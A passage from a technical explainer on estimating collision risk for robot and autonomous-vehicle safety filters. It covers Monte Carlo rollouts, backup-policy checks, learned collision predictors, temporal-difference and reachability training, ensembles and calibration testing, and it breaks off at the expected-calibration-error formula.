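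On a laptop, Monte Carlo with 10,000 samples took about 23 times as long as the three-circle calculation. With 1,000 samples it took only about twice as long, but the estimates varied too much for the planner. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated the same overtaking manoeuvre eight times with 1,000 samples. The car took a different path each time, and in four runs the planner at some point could not find a permitted manoeuvre. The circle method produced smooth paths without such failures at all three levels of uncertainty tested. A planner that searches for the best permitted path is especially sensitive to noise because it works right at the risk limit, where a small change in the estimate can make a permitted path forbidden.

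These calculations give the risk at one moment, whereas the filter needs the risk over the whole horizon. The two standard ways of combining the moments are to add up their risks or to treat them as independent and calculate

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-p_t)$$

where p_t is the risk at step t. Both can be badly wrong. Suppose a robot passes close to a pillar whose position it knows only roughly, and the risk is 1 per cent at each of 20 steps. The sum is 20 per cent and the product formula gives 18 per cent. But the pillar does not move between steps. If it is in the way at one step, it is probably in the way at the next, so the true risk may be only slightly above 1 per cent. Paiola and colleagues contrast this case with falling debris, where treating the moments as independent is reasonable.

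The error is large in realistic planning problems too. For one set of paths with a true risk of about 1 per cent, Janson and colleagues found that addition gave 23 per cent and the product formula 20 per cent. Checking more points along the path increases the overestimate, while checking too few misses collisions between them. Rollouts avoid the overestimate because each one follows a single pillar or pedestrian from start to finish and counts at most one collision.

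Several methods aim to keep the speed of direct calculation under less restrictive conditions. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, a 2025 paper on autonomous racing, calculates the risk at each instant for rectangular cars, then integrates it over the manoeuvre as a Poisson process. This avoids the simple sum but still treats separate stretches of time as independent. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) considers the severity of each kind of collision as well as the probability, and reports that the calculation is fast enough for real-time planning.

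Wang, Huang and Jasour (2020), in *Fast Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Learned Models of Agent Futures*, estimate risk from predictions that include several distinct possibilities, such as a car turning left or going straight. If each possibility is Gaussian, existing numerical methods can calculate the risk as accurately as required. For other distributions, they derive upper bounds from summary statistics such as the mean and variance. The fastest bound to compute, based on Chebyshev's inequality, can be far above the true risk. If the mean safety margin is three standard deviations above zero, the one-sided version gives a bound of 10 per cent, whereas the risk for a Gaussian margin is 0.13 per cent. One conference reviewer objected that the accuracy tests used the results of one of the paper's own methods as the correct answers, which guaranteed that this method would have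 zero error.

### Checking the backup policy under random disturbances

A filter can also judge an action by its worst rollout instead of estimating a probability. It might simulate the action under 20 disturbances, such as gusts of wind or changes in walking speed, and allow it only if the smallest safety margin is positive. This is simple, but the smallest margin does not measure how likely a collision is. If the disturbances are drawn from a realistic distribution, 20 rollouts without a collision show only that the probability of collision is below about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Disturbances picked by hand do not support any such bound.

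The result of a worst-case test also depends on the number of rollouts. If an action's true risk is 0.1 per cent, the test rejects it 2 per cent of the time with 20 rollouts and 63 per cent of the time with 1,000. A faster computer that allowed more rollouts would therefore make the robot reject more actions, even though the risk had not changed.

Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, use sampled rollouts to extend the backup check from deterministic to stochastic environments. They assume that the robot's dynamics are known apart from random disturbances, which come from a known distribution. The backup policy plans a path to a safe resting state and keeps correcting the robot's course to stay near that path.

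To check a proposed action, the filter predicts the next state and simulates the backup policy from there many times, with different disturbances. At each simulated step, it draws a box around all the simulated states. It accepts the action if every box lies within the safe region and the last box is also within a region where a stabilising controller can keep the robot.

The boxes come with a guarantee if there are enough rollouts. For a state with d variables, the required number n satisfies

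$$n\ge\frac{d\ln(2en/d)+\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where e is Euler's number. A box then contains the real state with probability at least 1 − ε, except for a chance δ that the sampled rollouts were unrepresentative. Over N + 1 boxes, both error probabilities add up, to at most (N + 1)ε and (N + 1)δ.

With four state variables, 20 steps and a limit of 1 per cent on each of the two totals, the formula requires about 390 million rollouts. The proof also uses d as the VC dimension of boxes, a measure of how flexibly they can fit data, but the standard value is 2d, which would nearly double the number of rollouts. If the filter only counted rollouts in which the backup policy failed, 459 without a failure would support the same 1 per cent risk at the same 99 per cent confidence. However, the backup policy also uses the boxes to determine how much distance to keep from obstacles when it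 plans its path.

Li and Bastani's experiments used 1,500 rollouts and calculated the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, instead of at every decision. They acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee. The filter still kept the robot safe in every run of three simulated tasks, each with 50 scenarios and three random seeds. If the 150 runs of a task were independent, its failure rate is below about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The original deterministic check, which ignores the disturbances, did not prevent all failures. In the hardest task, the robust filter reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20 per cent.

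Even with enough rollouts, the guarantee is weaker than in a deterministic environment, where a successful check ensures that the robot stays safe from then on. In a stochastic environment, every step carries a small chance of a disturbance large enough to push the robot out of the safe region, so Li and Bastani do not claim safety over an unlimited period.

### What the rollouts cost

The computing time for one decision is roughly

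$$\text{time}\approx\frac{A\,n\,N\,(t_{\text{move}}+c\,t_{\text{contact}})}{P}$$

where A is the number of candidate actions, n is the number of rollouts per action, and N is the number of steps in each. Every step takes time t_move to advance the simulated world and t_contact for each of c contact checks. P is the number of rollouts that the hardware can run at the same time.

For the delivery robot, evaluating one action with 2,995 rollouts of 20 steps each requires 59,900 simulated steps per decision. To finish within a tenth of a second on a single processor core, each step can take at most 1.7 microseconds. The plain Monte Carlo runs in the aircraft experiment took about 23 microseconds per step, including contact checks. At that speed, the robot would need 1.4 seconds. Comparing five candidate actions would take five times as long. Extra contact checks between steps, or more pedestrians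 and furniture, increase the time per step, c.

The filter can save time by ending each rollout at the first collision and ending the whole batch once the result is clear. If 10 of the first 20 rollouts collide, the risk is clearly above 0.1 per cent, and the filter need not run the other 2,975.

A graphics processor, which performs the same operation on thousands of data items at once, increases P. It suits rollouts well because they do not depend on each other. The steps within a rollout still have to run in order, so a longer horizon takes longer. Running 100 times as many rollouts reduces the standard error only by a factor of ten. Other programs also need the processor. *G-MAPP* (2026), a planner for a seven-jointed robot arm, runs both its model of the surroundings and its path search on a graphics processor, because both have to keep up with a changing scene.

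A planner that compares many candidate paths can also reuse the same random samples to estimate the risk of each path. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) gives an example with 400 candidate paths of 20 steps each, which requires 8,000 collision probabilities per decision. For each time step, the planner scatters one set of random points over the area the paths cover and calculates how likely pedestrians are to be at each point. It then estimates each path's risk from the points within that path's collision zone. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) reuses samples in the same way and accounts for errors in the robot's own position.

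This saves much computation because the planner predicts the pedestrians' movements once instead of 400 times. However, the prediction is then the same for every path the robot might take, so it cannot include a pedestrian who steps aside for one path but not another.

### Why assumed behaviour can matter more than the number of rollouts

A robot has to measure where another vehicle is and predict where it will go, and Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that the prediction adds the most uncertainty. More rollouts do not correct a wrong prediction, because the error is in the model. Suppose 3 per cent of real pedestrians turn straight into the robot, but the simulator assumes 1 per cent and counts the other 2 per cent among those who keep to the wall. The true risk is then 0.06, above the 0.05 threshold, while the simulated risk is 0.04, below it. At about 100 rollouts, the standard error falls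 to 0.02, the size of this mistake, and with more rollouts the wrong assumption is the larger source of error.

How long people keep moving the same way can matter even more. Suppose a pedestrian is a metre from the robot's path, and her sideways speed has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. If the simulator draws a new speed at every step, the random movements largely cancel out. After 2 seconds, the standard deviation of her position is 22 centimetres, and the probability that she has moved a metre towards the path is about 4 in a million. If the simulator draws her speed once and keeps it, the standard deviation is 1 metre and the probability is 16 per cent. Both simulators would match recordings of her speed at random moments, so engineers have to compare them with whole recorded paths.

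Reactions to the robot are even harder to model. If simulated pedestrians always make way, the rollouts have few collisions and the filter may let the robot drive straight at people. If they never make way, the robot may keep stopping in a crowd that would have let it through. Engineers can train a model of these reactions on recordings, for example a world model, which is a network trained to predict how the surroundings change, but rare behaviour is also rare in recordings. If 1 in 100 pedestrians behaves in a certain way, the same standard error formula shows that engineers need about 9,900 independent encounters to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value. Those encounters must be recorded in places like those where the robot will work.

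## Training a network to predict collisions

With 2,995 rollouts per decision and ten decisions a second, the delivery robot's filter would run about 30,000 rollouts for every second of driving and discard the results each time. An engineer can instead run the simulations before deployment and train a risk predictor on the outcomes. The filter would run one million rollouts in about 33 seconds of driving, but the same number used for training would have to cover every situation the robot may meet later. Wulfe, Chintakindi and colleagues (2018) took this approach for highway driving in *Real-Time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*. They simulated crashes up to 20 seconds ahead during training, so that on the road the car would only have to run the network.

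### Learning from labelled rollouts

The most direct method is supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. As described earlier, Kiemel and colleagues get each example from a rollout of the backup policy, with a label c of 1 for a collision and 0 for none. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy between its output q and the label:

$$L(q,c)=-c\ln q-(1-c)\ln(1-q)$$

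This loss is largest for confident mistakes. If a rollout ends in a collision, the loss is 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 4.6 for an output of 0.01.

Although every label is 0 or 1, the average loss is lowest when the output equals the probability of a collision. Suppose the training data contain 100 records of exactly the same state and action, and 7 of them end in a collision. The network has to give the same output for all 100, so the average loss is −0.07 ln q − 0.93 ln(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives

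$$-\frac{0.07}{q}+\frac{0.93}{1-q}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=0.07$$

The average loss is 0.25 at q = 0.07, compared with 0.33 at 0.01 and 0.32 at 0.20. The same calculation works for any proportion. As the number of records grows, the proportion and the best output both approach the true risk. With only 100 records, the true risk could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 per cent.

Squared error also has its minimum at q = 0.07. But the total absolute error over the 100 records is 7(1 − q) + 93q = 7 + 86q, which is lowest at q = 0, so a network trained on absolute error would predict no collision risk.

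Real training data rarely contain exactly the same state twice. The network gives similar outputs for similar states, so in effect it averages over neighbouring records. This works well where the risk changes gradually, but badly where a few centimetres separate a near miss from a crash.

Small risks are also harder to learn than large ones. If the true risk is 4 per cent, an output of 8 per cent raises the average loss by 0.013. If the true risk is 0.1 per cent, an output of 0.2 per cent is also double the true value but raises the loss by only 0.0003. Training therefore does little to correct errors in the estimates of low risks, which a strict threshold depends on.

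An engineer can also simulate each state several times and use the share of simulations that end in a collision as the label. For one of their datasets, Wulfe and colleagues simulated 70,000 vehicle trajectories 100 times each. The network's best output is the same whether the label is this share or the result of a single simulation. Simulating a state 100 times makes its label less noisy, but simulating each state once would cover 100 times as many states with the same number of simulations.

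### Giving the network the action or the next state

A filter has to compare actions, so the network's input must depend on the proposed action. Kiemel and colleagues tried two networks. One takes the current state and the action. The other takes only a state, and the filter gives it the state predicted to follow the action. Both learn from the same rollouts, because each record stores the state, the action, the next state and the label.

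A network that takes the action as input has to learn both how the action moves the robot and how dangerous the result is. The filter doesn't need to forecast the obstacles' movement, because the network learns an average over their possible movements. A network that takes the next state as input has less to learn, but the filter must supply that state. The robot's own motion takes only a short calculation. For the obstacles, the filter can either treat them as stationary for one step or forecast their movement, for instance with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so treating her as stationary introduces a small position error.

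The next-state network also leaves out the risk of a collision between the current state and the next. Kiemel and colleagues found that this network gave the longest time between collisions at a given override rate, provided the filter could forecast the obstacles' next state.

They also tried giving this network only the current state, without the proposed action. Such a filter cannot distinguish a harmless action from a reckless one, so it intervenes only once the robot is in a risky state, which is often too late.

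### Labels based on distance

Some designers change the labels to make the output vary more smoothly. In *SIGN*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a collision predictor for a drone that searches a building for the place shown in a photograph. The predictor receives the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 16 directions, up to 3 metres, and the proposed forward and turning speeds. At first, they set the label to 1 if the simulator reported a collision and 0 otherwise. The output did not rise steadily as the drone approached an obstacle, so it gave little early warning.

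Yan and colleagues therefore added soft labels, which depend on the distance d to the nearest obstacle in metres:

$$c_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10\,(0.3-d/3)}}$$

The soft label is 0.5 at 0.9 metres and rises towards 1 as the drone gets closer. The training data contain hard and soft labels in equal proportion. Hard labels are necessary because a soft label does not depend on the action. A drone 0.6 metres from a wall gets the same soft label whether it flies towards the wall or turns away.

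The mixture changes what the output means. Cross-entropy is lowest at the average label, so a perfectly trained network outputs the average of the collision probability and the soft label. Yan and colleagues replace actions with an output above 0.5, and explain that such an output means the drone is less than 0.9 metres from an obstacle. That would be true of a network trained on soft labels alone. With the mixture, the output reaches 0.5 only if the collision probability and the soft label add up to 1:

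| Distance to nearest obstacle | Soft label | Collision probability at which the output reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 m | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 m | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 m | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The threshold of 0.5 is therefore a probability limit that becomes stricter near obstacles. This may be a sensible rule, but the output is no longer a collision risk, so a filter cannot compare it with a risk threshold such as 0.05.

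When the output is too high, the filter slows the drone and turns it towards the freer side, in up to five small corrections. If that is not enough, the drone stops moving forward and rotates on the spot. Of 90 simulated flights among poles, 87 reached the goal without a collision. The other three failed mainly because inaccurate predictions made the drone react too late.

A longer prediction horizon is another way to get an early warning. If the label is positive whenever a collision occurs within the next 20 steps, it covers states up to 2 seconds before a crash, and the network's output is still a probability.

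### Learning from later predictions

A hard label records only how a rollout ended. If a pedestrian steps in front of the robot and narrowly misses it, the label is 0, the same as if she had stayed at the wall, even though other records show that her position was dangerous. Temporal-difference learning uses what the network has learned from those records by training it partly on its own predictions for later states.

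Let P_i(s) be the probability of a collision within the next i steps from state s, with a fixed policy in control. Either the first step ends in a collision, or the risk that remains is that of the next state over i − 1 steps:

$$P_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[c_1+(1-c_1)\,P_{i-1}(s_1)\right],\qquad P_0=0$$

Here c₁ is 1 if the first step ends in a collision, s₁ is the next state, and 𝔼 is the average over everything that could happen in that step. The label for training P_i is the value inside the brackets, computed from a recorded step.

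The label for a 20-step risk has to use the 19-step prediction at the next state, because one step has passed. The 20-step prediction would also count collisions at step 21. The network therefore needs a separate output for every horizon from 1 to N.

A three-step example shows the calculation. The backup policy is driving, and "clear" means that there is no further risk.

| State | What happens next | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
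|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian leaves the wall | B with probability 0.2, otherwise clear | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| B: pedestrian is in the robot's path | C with probability 0.5, otherwise clear | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C: pedestrian is right in front of the robot | collision with probability 0.4, otherwise clear | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The one-step risk in C is 0.4. The two-step risk in B is half of that, 0.2, and the three-step risk in A is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

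If the robot records many runs from A, hard labels assign 1 to the 4 per cent that end in a collision and 0 to the rest. Temporal-difference learning assigns P₂(B) = 0.2 to the 20 per cent that reach B and 0 to the rest. Both sets of labels average 0.04, but the variance is 0.0384 for the hard labels and 0.0064 for the temporal-difference labels. Once the network predicts the risk in B accurately, temporal-difference learning therefore needs only a sixth as many runs from A for the same precision.

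The drawback is that errors spread from one estimate to another. If the network wrongly estimates the risk in B as 0.1, it will learn 0.02 for A. A new network also has to learn the risk in C first, then in B, then in A. Over a 20-step horizon this can take a long time.

A compromise is to observe n steps before using a prediction. The label for a horizon of i steps is then

$$G_i^{(n)}=C_n+(1-C_n)\,P_{i-n}(s_n)$$

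where C_n is 1 if a collision occurs within the first n steps. With n = 1 this is the label above, and with n = i it is the ordinary hard label. A method called TD(λ) averages the labels for all values of n, with weights that depend on a number λ between 0 and 1:

$$G_i^{\lambda}=(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{n-1}G_i^{(n)}+\lambda^{i-1}G_i^{(i)}$$

The weights add up to 1. With λ = 0.8 and i = 3, they are 0.20, 0.16 and 0.64. If a run passes through A, B and C without a collision, the three labels for A are 0.2, 0.4 and 0, and their weighted average is 0.104. If the run ends in a collision, the last label is 1 and the weighted average is 0.744. The mean of this weighted average over all possible runs from A is again 0.04.

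Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch (2024), in *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning*, applied this method to driving under the name CollisionPro. The paper's formulas omit the collision signal of step n and give the weights different exponents, apparently through misprints. The network takes three successive overhead images of the traffic and has 20 outputs, for horizons from 0.1 to 2 seconds. A filter can use these outputs to account for urgency, because a 10 per cent risk within 1 second leaves less time to react than the same risk within 3 seconds.

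Collision risk cannot decrease as the horizon gets longer, so each output also receives the previous one as an input, and the loss penalises any decrease between them. The loss also penalises outputs below 0 or above 1.

Steinecker and colleagues collected their data in CARLA, a driving simulator. They placed the car in a town with 30 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Many of the other drivers sped, ignored traffic lights or followed too closely, and the car itself drove 25 per cent over the speed limit. Of 2,000 episodes, each lasting up to 5 minutes, 744 ended in a collision. They trained the network with λ = 0.8, looking at most 10 steps ahead before relying on a prediction.

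On new episodes, the average difference between predicted and observed collisions settled near zero, so the network had little overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate them. It recognised collisions less reliably the further ahead they were. Steinecker and colleagues think this is mainly because the images do not show what other road users intend to do. If so, more training would not help much.

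A safety filter could not use this network without changes. The predictions assume the car keeps following its normal driving policy, and the network does not take a proposed action as input. Steinecker and colleagues plan to add actions as an input, but expect their approach to work only for a limited set of choices, such as changing lanes or staying in the same one.

### Scoring states by their smallest margin

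Collision labels also ignore near misses. A robot that passes a pedestrian at 5 centimetres gets the same label as one that passes at 2 metres. A safety value function uses this information by predicting the smallest margin on the path ahead, which Policy Library CBF calculates from rollouts. With h(s) again as the margin in state s, a fixed policy in a deterministic environment has the value

$$V(s)=\min_{t\ge 0}h(s_t)=\min\{h(s),\,V(s')\}$$

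where s′ is the next state. The second equality is the safety Bellman equation. If the margins along a path are 1.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 metres, the values are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. A negative value means that a collision lies ahead. Many papers reverse the sign, so that positive values indicate danger.

Ranking actions by their average smallest margin can favour the one more likely to cause a collision. Suppose one action always takes the robot past a pedestrian with a smallest margin of 0.05 metres, so it has no collision risk. Another passes her at 1 metre in 96 of 100 futures and hits her in the other four, with a margin of −0.05 metres. Its average smallest margin is higher, at about 0.96 metres, but its collision risk is 4 per cent. Using the worst possible margin avoids this mistake but, like the worst-case test described earlier, does not show how likely a collision is.

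The safety Bellman equation is difficult to train on because it has false solutions. If no margin is ever below −5, a network that outputs −5 for every state satisfies it perfectly, since the smaller of h(s) and −5 is always −5. The standard solution, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, attribute to Fisac and colleagues, is to add a discount factor γ just below 1:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min\{h(s),\,V(s')\}$$

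Each update now shrinks any error by at least the factor γ, so training can converge to a single solution. However, discounting gives less weight to distant collisions. Suppose the margin stays at 1 metre for 20 steps and then drops to −0.1 at collision. The true value at the start is −0.1, but the discounted equation gives 0.87 with γ = 0.9, 0.10 with γ = 0.99 and −0.08 with γ = 0.999. With the first two settings, a filter would treat the starting state as safe even though a collision is unavoidable.

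Chen and colleagues replace the one-step update with a longer look ahead. For each training example, they draw a random number of steps n and take the smallest margin over those steps. With probability δⁿ, they also include the network's prediction at the end. Any δ below 1 makes the errors shrink, so the margins need no discount. The average number of steps is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 for the main setting of λ = 0.99, although in the experiments they capped n at 200 for each example. As λ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true smallest margin.

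They tested the method on a walking humanoid robot. The data consisted of about 2 million states from 2,048 simulated robots, each running for 1,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of states leading to a fall or collision that each network wrongly classified as safe. The last column gives the results for a network trained by ordinary supervised learning on the smallest margin in each complete run.

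| Test | One-step discounted update | λ-Reachability | Supervised on complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 49.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rough ground, simulated | 59.7 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 60.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Pushes, real robot | 45.2 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 72.2 | 30.5 | 23.2 |

Looking many steps ahead accounts for most of the improvement. With λ = 0, the method looks only one step ahead, and its simulated results were about as poor as those of the discounted update. Short training may have widened the gap, since the simulated tests allowed only 2,000 updates and one-step methods pass information back slowly. Supervised training did at least as well as the new method in every test, so the argument for the new method applies only to data without complete runs.

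The networks learned only in simulation. λ-Reachability and the supervised network both missed far more danger on the real robot than in any simulated test. The one-step update missed about half of the danger or more in nearly every test. For pushes, looking about two steps ahead worked slightly better than the main setting and missed 18.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the distant future less predictable.

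Some of their training choices also bias the network towards rating states as safe. Because the update takes a minimum, a prediction that is too low can spread to earlier states and persist. To prevent this, the network starts by rating every state as safe, and the update uses the higher of two networks' predictions. A dangerous state missing from the data may therefore keep its safe rating.

Chen and colleagues score states under one fixed walking policy. *FAITH* instead scores an action by the best smallest margin that is still achievable after it:

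$$Q(s,a)=\min\left\{h(s),\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right\}$$

Searching for the best next action a′ is slow for a robot with 29 joints, so a backup policy learns to propose it. A third network, the filter, learns to change the task policy's action as little as possible while keeping the predicted margin positive. If no action keeps it positive, the filter is trained to choose the action with the least predicted harm. The robot then needs only one pass through the task policy and one through the filter. In a simulated driving task, the learned filter had no failures. Choosing among 1,025 sampled actions instead was 18 times slower and kept 96.9 per cent of runs safe.

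In the main test, a simulated humanoid had to keep every part of its body out of an area representing a person. While walking with the filter, it stayed out in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.4 per cent without the filter, and kept 97 per cent of its task reward. When it was pushed at the start, it stayed out in 85.5 per cent of runs with the filter and 21.5 per cent without. It learned to fall away from the person when it could not keep its balance.

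A conventional filter based on a simplified model of the robot kept 84.5 per cent of the runs with pushes safe. If the runs were independent, the difference from *FAITH* could be due to chance. The method assumes deterministic dynamics, and the trials on a real humanoid were demonstrations without failure statistics.

### Making up for rare collisions

Collisions are common in some simulated training data, such as the random-start runs of Kiemel and colleagues, but extremely rare on real roads. Wulfe and colleagues cite about two collisions per million vehicle miles in the United States. At 30 miles an hour, roughly one 2-second stretch of driving in 30 million would contain a crash. A network that always outputs zero would therefore have a very low average error on data from real roads.

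The network can instead predict an event that is more frequent than collisions, such as hard braking. Wulfe and colleagues point out that this works only if the substitute is closely related to collisions and covers most of the ways they happen.

Another approach is to train the network on collisions more often. Steinecker and colleagues drew each record that involved a collision with probability 0.25 and each of the others with probability 0.025, a tenfold difference. Without a correction, this inflates the predicted risk. In the earlier example with 7 collisions in 100 records, the network would train on 7 collisions for every 9.3 safe outcomes and learn a risk of 7/16.3 = 0.43. To correct for this, they multiplied the loss of every collision record by 0.025/0.25 = 0.1. The 7 collisions then have a total weight of 0.7, against 9.3 for the safe outcomes, so the best output is again 0.07.

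An engineer can also correct the output after training. If collisions appeared k times too often and the network outputs q, the risk is

$$p=\frac{q}{q+k(1-q)}$$

With k = 10 and q = 0.43, this gives 0.07. Oversampling gives collisions more weight in training but adds no information. A network trained repeatedly on the same 744 crashes may memorise them.

Running more simulations of dangerous situations adds information, and the resulting data may not need a correction. If the engineer starts more rollouts with the pedestrian close to the robot, the risk in each of those states stays the same, and the network learns it from more examples. A correction is needed if the engineer selects by something that is not in the network's input. Suppose half of the simulated pedestrians intend to leave the wall, instead of one in ten. The backup policy hits 40 per cent of those who leave, so the network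 learns a risk of 0.20 instead of 0.04. The records then need weights of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for pedestrians who leave and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for those who stay.

Wulfe and colleagues generated dangerous traffic by learning from data how distances, speeds and driver behaviour tend to occur together, then shifting these probabilities towards scenes with frequent crashes and recording the weights. Their network's inputs included how aggressive and attentive each driver was. A real car cannot observe these traits directly, and their simulations suggest that the traits matter more for predictions further ahead.

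Making simulated road users more reckless changes the risk itself. Steinecker and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained in such traffic may overestimate the danger in normal traffic.

### Choosing which states to simulate

The delivery robot's state consists of eight numbers. Dividing each number into ten ranges gives 100 million combinations, so a million records cover at most 1 per cent of them. The network has to predict collisions for the rest from nearby examples.

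Kiemel and colleagues collect training records from a wide range of states. They place the obstacles at random, sample arm positions until they find one without contact, and then add random speeds and accelerations that the joints can physically follow. Many of these states will never occur in normal work, but a task policy that is still learning may put the robot almost anywhere. Because the records cover so many states, the risk network does not have to change as the policy learns.

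The alternative is to record what the learning robot does. This concentrates the data on relevant states, but the better the robot becomes at avoiding danger, the fewer dangerous states it records. *FAITH* therefore keeps old records of unsafe and borderline moments, and sometimes lets the backup policy take control so that its actions are recorded too. Replacing these backup runs with ordinary filtered runs reduced the share of safe runs from 100 to 84 per cent in a simple braking task and from 100 to 98 per cent in the driving task, probably because training then relied on the network's scores for backup actions that rarely appeared in the data.

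The time needed to collect the data depends mainly on the simulator. The aircraft simulation described earlier takes 23 microseconds per step, so a million rollouts of 20 steps take about 8 minutes on one processor core. A detailed simulator with cameras and traffic is far slower. The CollisionPro dataset represents up to 167 hours of driving.

The labels apply only to one backup policy, one robot and one kind of surroundings, so the simulations may have to be run again. For example, the old labels no longer apply if worn brakes reduce the robot's braking rate or the engineer changes the backup policy. A different horizon also requires new labels, unless the network already has an output for it.

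Wulfe and colleagues trained a network on simulated and real records. Their method encourages the network to rely on patterns that look alike in both, and they report that adding simulated data improved its predictions for real traffic.

### Recognising unfamiliar situations

The robot will eventually meet something new, however carefully engineers choose the training states, and an ordinary network doesn't flag unfamiliar situations. If the corridor robot's network was trained only on people walking, it will still output a collision probability for someone on a scooter. An output of 0.5 could mean that half of similar training cases ended in a collision, or that the training data included no similar cases.

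An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, can help tell these cases apart. Kahn and colleagues built theirs by bootstrapping. With a dataset of 1,000 records, for example, this means drawing 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, training one network on them, and then drawing again for the next network. The networks all learn nearly the same answer where there are many similar records, but their answers tend to differ where there are few, because each network was trained on different examples and started from different random weights.

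Bootstrapping requires several networks to run at every decision. Kahn and colleagues used 50 in simulation but only 5 on the real machines, where there was less time to compute. To get more variation from each network, they also used dropout, which repeats the prediction with different randomly chosen units switched off each time. Dropout takes little compute but tends to underestimate the uncertainty.

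The filter combines the answers into a cautious estimate:

$$\tilde p=\sigma\left(\bar f+k\,s_f\right),\qquad \sigma(f)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

Each network first produces an unrestricted number f, which σ converts into a probability. The cautious estimate is σ(f̄ + k·s_f), where f̄ and s_f are the mean and standard deviation of f across the networks. Kahn and colleagues measure the spread before the conversion because the probabilities can all be close to zero even when the values of f differ widely. Suppose three networks produce −9, −6 and −3, which correspond to risks of 0.01, 0.25 and 4.7 per cent. The mean is −6 and the standard deviation is 3, so with k = 2 the estimate is σ(0), or 50 per cent. Adding two standard deviations to the mean probability would give only 7 per cent.

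Kahn and colleagues tested whether the ensemble did more than make the drone cautious everywhere. In simulation, they replaced the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions with a constant. Small constants did not make training safer, and a large one did so only by making the drone much slower. The measured standard deviation gave a better balance between speed and safety.

The results on real machines were more modest. The model car had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, based on only two training runs per setting. The quadrotor had fewer crashes, especially at high speed, but took longer to reach its target speed.

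The networks can agree and still be wrong, because they learn from the same source of data. If a simulator contains no scooters, for example, all of them may treat a scooter as a fast pedestrian and make the same wrong prediction. A filter can respond to disagreement by slowing the agent down or handing control to the backup policy, but without further assumptions, disagreement does not indicate how large the error might be.

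## Testing a predictor and setting the risk threshold

The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, so an engineer has to compare a risk predictor's outputs with outcomes that were not used to train it. The engineer can then use the measured errors to set the risk threshold.

### Holding out whole episodes

Before training, the engineer sets aside whole episodes as test data rather than single time steps. Consecutive states in the corridor are a tenth of a second apart. If one is in the training data and the next is in the test data, a network that has only memorised the first will also do well on the second.

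Steps from the same episode are not separate evidence. With a 20-step horizon, one recorded crash can produce 20 positive labels, all from the same pedestrian making the same turn, so a test set with 1,000 positive labels may contain only 50 collisions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) avoids this by taking only one hazard from each of 598 episodes when it sets a threshold.

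In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) train networks to predict from camera images whether a car will stay on its track or in its lane, or whether a pole will stay upright. They divide their data into one set for training the network, a second for tuning it and correcting its probabilities, a third for calculating error bounds, and a fourth for the final scores. For a simulated racing car, the training set has 240,000 examples and each of the others has 60,000.

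The labels also have to match what the network predicts. R_N is defined with the backup policy acting after the proposed action, so a recording in which the task policy stayed in control doesn't provide the right label. The engineer has to restart the simulator from the test state and run the backup policy. The label also has to cover the same time interval as the prediction. *Beyond the Cube* (2026), which estimates collision risks for orbital debris, distinguishes between scoring a probability against the interval it describes and scoring it against the previous one.

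### Comparing predicted risks with collision frequencies

A predictor is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed collision frequencies. Of 1,000 decisions with a predicted risk of 0.04, about 40 should end in a collision. To test this, the engineer groups the predictions by size and compares each group's average prediction with its collision frequency. A plot of these pairs is called a reliability diagram.

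Here is an invented example for the delivery robot, with 10,000 independent test decisions:

| Average predicted risk | Decisions | Collisions predicted | Collisions observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 9,000 | 36 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 900 | 9 | 9 | 1% |
| 4% | 100 | 4 | 22 | 22% |
| **All: 0.49%** | **10,000** | **49** | **49** | **0.49%** |

The predictor's overall average is exactly right, but it underestimates the risk of the most dangerous decisions by a factor of more than five. Chance cannot explain this, because with 22 collisions in 100 decisions, the true risk is between about 15 and 31 per cent. At a threshold of 0.05, the filter would allow all 100 of these actions.

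A common summary measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), hides the problem:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|f_b-\bar p_b\right|$$

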